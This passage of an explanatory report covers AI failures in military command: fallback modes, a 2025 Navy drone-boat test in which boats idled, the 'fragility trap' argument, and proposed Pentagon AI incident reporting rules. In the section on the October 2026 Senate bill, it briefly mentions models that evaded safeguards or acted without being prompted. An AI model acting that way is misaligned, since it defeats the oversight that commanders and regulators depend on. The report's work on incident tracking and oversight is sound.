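A fallback mode has to survive the fault that disables the main system. If the brigade's paper map is a printout of the agent's record from 09:30, it shows the same false road. The engineer officer's map works because she gets her information by radio from the people clearing the mines. Someone also has to keep the map current while the agent is working, which seems like wasted effort on most days. If a clerk updates it every half hour, the staff may switch to a map that is 30 minutes old.

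Manual work is usually slower. If staff who keep up with 20 decisions an hour using the agent can make only eight without it, the backlog reaches 36 after three hours. The commander therefore has to decide beforehand which work to drop. The brigade might keep planning for casualties and ammunition and postpone everything else. It also has to practise working manually, since those skills decay without use.

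The staff could turn off only the agent's inferences and keep a map of direct reports, rather than switch everything off. They also need a rule about who can order either step. A duty officer who can act alone will react quickly but may sometimes do so unnecessarily, while one who has to wake a colonel for approval will tend to delay.

Whether it is safe for a system to stop depends on its job. A tool that recommends strikes can usually stop without immediate danger, but one that warns of incoming drones can't. Stopping can also create a hazard at sea. In a May 2025 test, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel worked overnight to tow them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes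 from Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post that quotes The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. But in a routine follow-up report, Navy personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military, and four sailors added warnings of a kind the Journal called unusual for such a document.

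Anduril's reply confirms the main facts. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky reports that the company said a software fault had forced crews to tow several vessels to shore, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place for problems to surface because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also said that the failures reported in the press were a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests it runs. Its chief executive told Semafor that this is what happens when a company disrupts an industry. The point about exercises is fair, since a fault found there does far less harm than one found in a war. But fixing the software doesn't address the sailors' complaint about the company's representatives.

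Public accounts don't explain why the boats rejected their inputs. The designers may even have intended the boats to stop, because idling is safer than acting on an order the software can't interpret. But an idle boat is an obstacle to the vessels around it. Reuters reported that in a separate Navy test that July, a drone boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix a software glitch. A second fallback, such as simple remote control that doesn't use the main software, might have let crews steer the boats home. Having extra boats also gave the Navy little protection, because one fault stopped a dozen that ran the same software.

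### Does speed make command fragile?

*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control*, by Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), warns that handing command functions to AI could lead to a "fragility trap". It observes that military writing on AI mostly values faster decisions. In the extreme case, called the "battlefield singularity", machines decide faster than people can follow. An AI built for speed may fail to recognise a new kind of event yet keep recommending actions just as quickly, and by then people have handed over so much of the work that they can't easily step in. The AI may also have no representation of the war's purpose, because a commander's sense of when a battle is worth fighting is hard, and perhaps impossible, to turn into a measurable target. A force could therefore respond faster than its enemy in every engagement and still bring about a strategic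 disaster.

The brigade's recall supports part of this argument. A headquarters that makes decisions faster without also detecting mistakes faster has more to undo each time something goes wrong. If a better tool lets the staff make 60 decisions an hour instead of 20, a mistake that lasts 45 minutes leaves 45 decisions to re-examine instead of 15. To keep the number at 15, the staff would have to find the mistake within 15 minutes.

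Simpson and colleagues propose designing for "antifragility", the risk writer Nassim Taleb's term for the ability to improve because of shocks rather than merely survive them. An antifragile headquarters would retain the lessons of each failure and prepare for a worse one. It would keep spare capacity, limit its losses while staying ready to exploit an opportunity, and deliberately subject itself to small stresses. The brigade could cut its data links for an hour in every exercise, or plant a false road report and time how long the staff take to find it. Anduril's defence of its failed tests relies on much the same idea, which works only if someone records the failures and acts on them.

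The argument is conceptual and untested by experiment, and it predates the use of language-model agents in headquarters. It also depends heavily on a system-level memory of past experience, and an agent's memory may be what has gone wrong. Preparing for a worse shock can go too far, as when an air defence unit that missed one drone lowers its detection threshold until false alarms overwhelm the crew. Simpson and colleagues accept that a force can learn from a rare catastrophe only if it survives. They also do not reject optimisation outright, since designers could in principle optimise for flexibility and resilience along with speed. Slowness has drawbacks too, because a staff that takes an hour to check a warning may lose the battle in that time.

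Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision support system, and to prepare those forces to change its settings as conditions and acceptable risk change. The brigade's commander might let the agent record clearance reports but require engineers to confirm that a road is clear before ambulances use it. CSET also recommends thorough training for operators, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations.

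Units would certify regularly and share performance data with analysts and testers. If a unit certifies every January and the vendor updates the model monthly, the December model may be 11 updates newer than the one the unit certified on. A large update should probably trigger a new check.

CSET also recommends giving military units a responsible AI officer, modelled on existing safety programmes for accidents. This officer would pass on new information, report incidents to a higher authority and document system flaws and user mistakes. The engineer officer with the paper map would then have someone outside her own brigade to tell. An AI officer who answers only to the brigade's commander may be reluctant to report embarrassing failures, so the officer would need a separate reporting line to that higher authority. CSET based its advice on a review of proposed uses and their limitations, and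 it is not yet known how much each measure would reduce failures.

### Who would have to report a failure?

No federal programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026). The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create one at the Pentagon. The subcommittee draft of May 2026 defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, exceeds its approved limits, or causes a material drop in performance. It defines a "covered AI vulnerability" as an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise integrity, create safety risks or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

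These definitions are broad enough that the false road entry would count even if every vehicle stopped in time, because it could foreseeably have killed someone. The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship would probably count for the same reason. The Minab strike is harder to classify because Maven reportedly recommended the school from an outdated record, and a contractor could argue that the record caused the harm and the AI only passed it on.

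The draft would have the Secretary of Defense name an official to manage the reporting, tracking, analysis and repair of AI incidents. The Pentagon would also create a protected way for service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors to report incidents, and would share the lessons. Wiley Rein notes that it is unclear who would have to report. Someone who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but could still face it on other grounds.

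The programme would also need the exposure figures that Pan and colleagues ask for. Forty reports about a tool with 100,000 users may be less worrying than ten about a tool with 1,000. Without these figures, a careful unit that reports everything will also look worse than a careless one.

The House passed its bill, which still included the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk. A Senate vote to begin debate on that chamber's own version had failed eight days earlier. The Senate version, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved 18–9 in June, directs the Pentagon to set up a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

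By 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a compromise, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January. Senator Tim Kaine expects the policy bill and the defence spending bill to be settled together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress finishes neither before the new members take their seats, the House bill lapses and the reporting programme will need a new bill.

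Vincent reports that the bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would apply to companies that supply models under Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

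These deadlines suit oversight better than a headquarters. A staff making 20 decisions an hour around the clock makes 3,360 in seven days, and the countdown may start late if a company is slow to judge an issue material. But a supplier can see a flaw that affects every customer, whereas the brigade would know only about its road. The House programme would collect reports from the systems' users, so the two proposals would complement each other.

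In the meantime, investigators can examine individual cases. In their September 2026 letter about the Minab strike and the Chinese ship, Senators Warner, Reed and Coons asked Secretary Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. According to Gulf News, the senators also want more public disclosure of the findings and accuse the Pentagon of treating governance requirements as obstacles to faster adoption. They wrote that strong professional standards should keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report that agencies distribute, but no detection method described here could guarantee that. An inspector general with access to the logs and the officers could still find out whether a routine check or luck stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.
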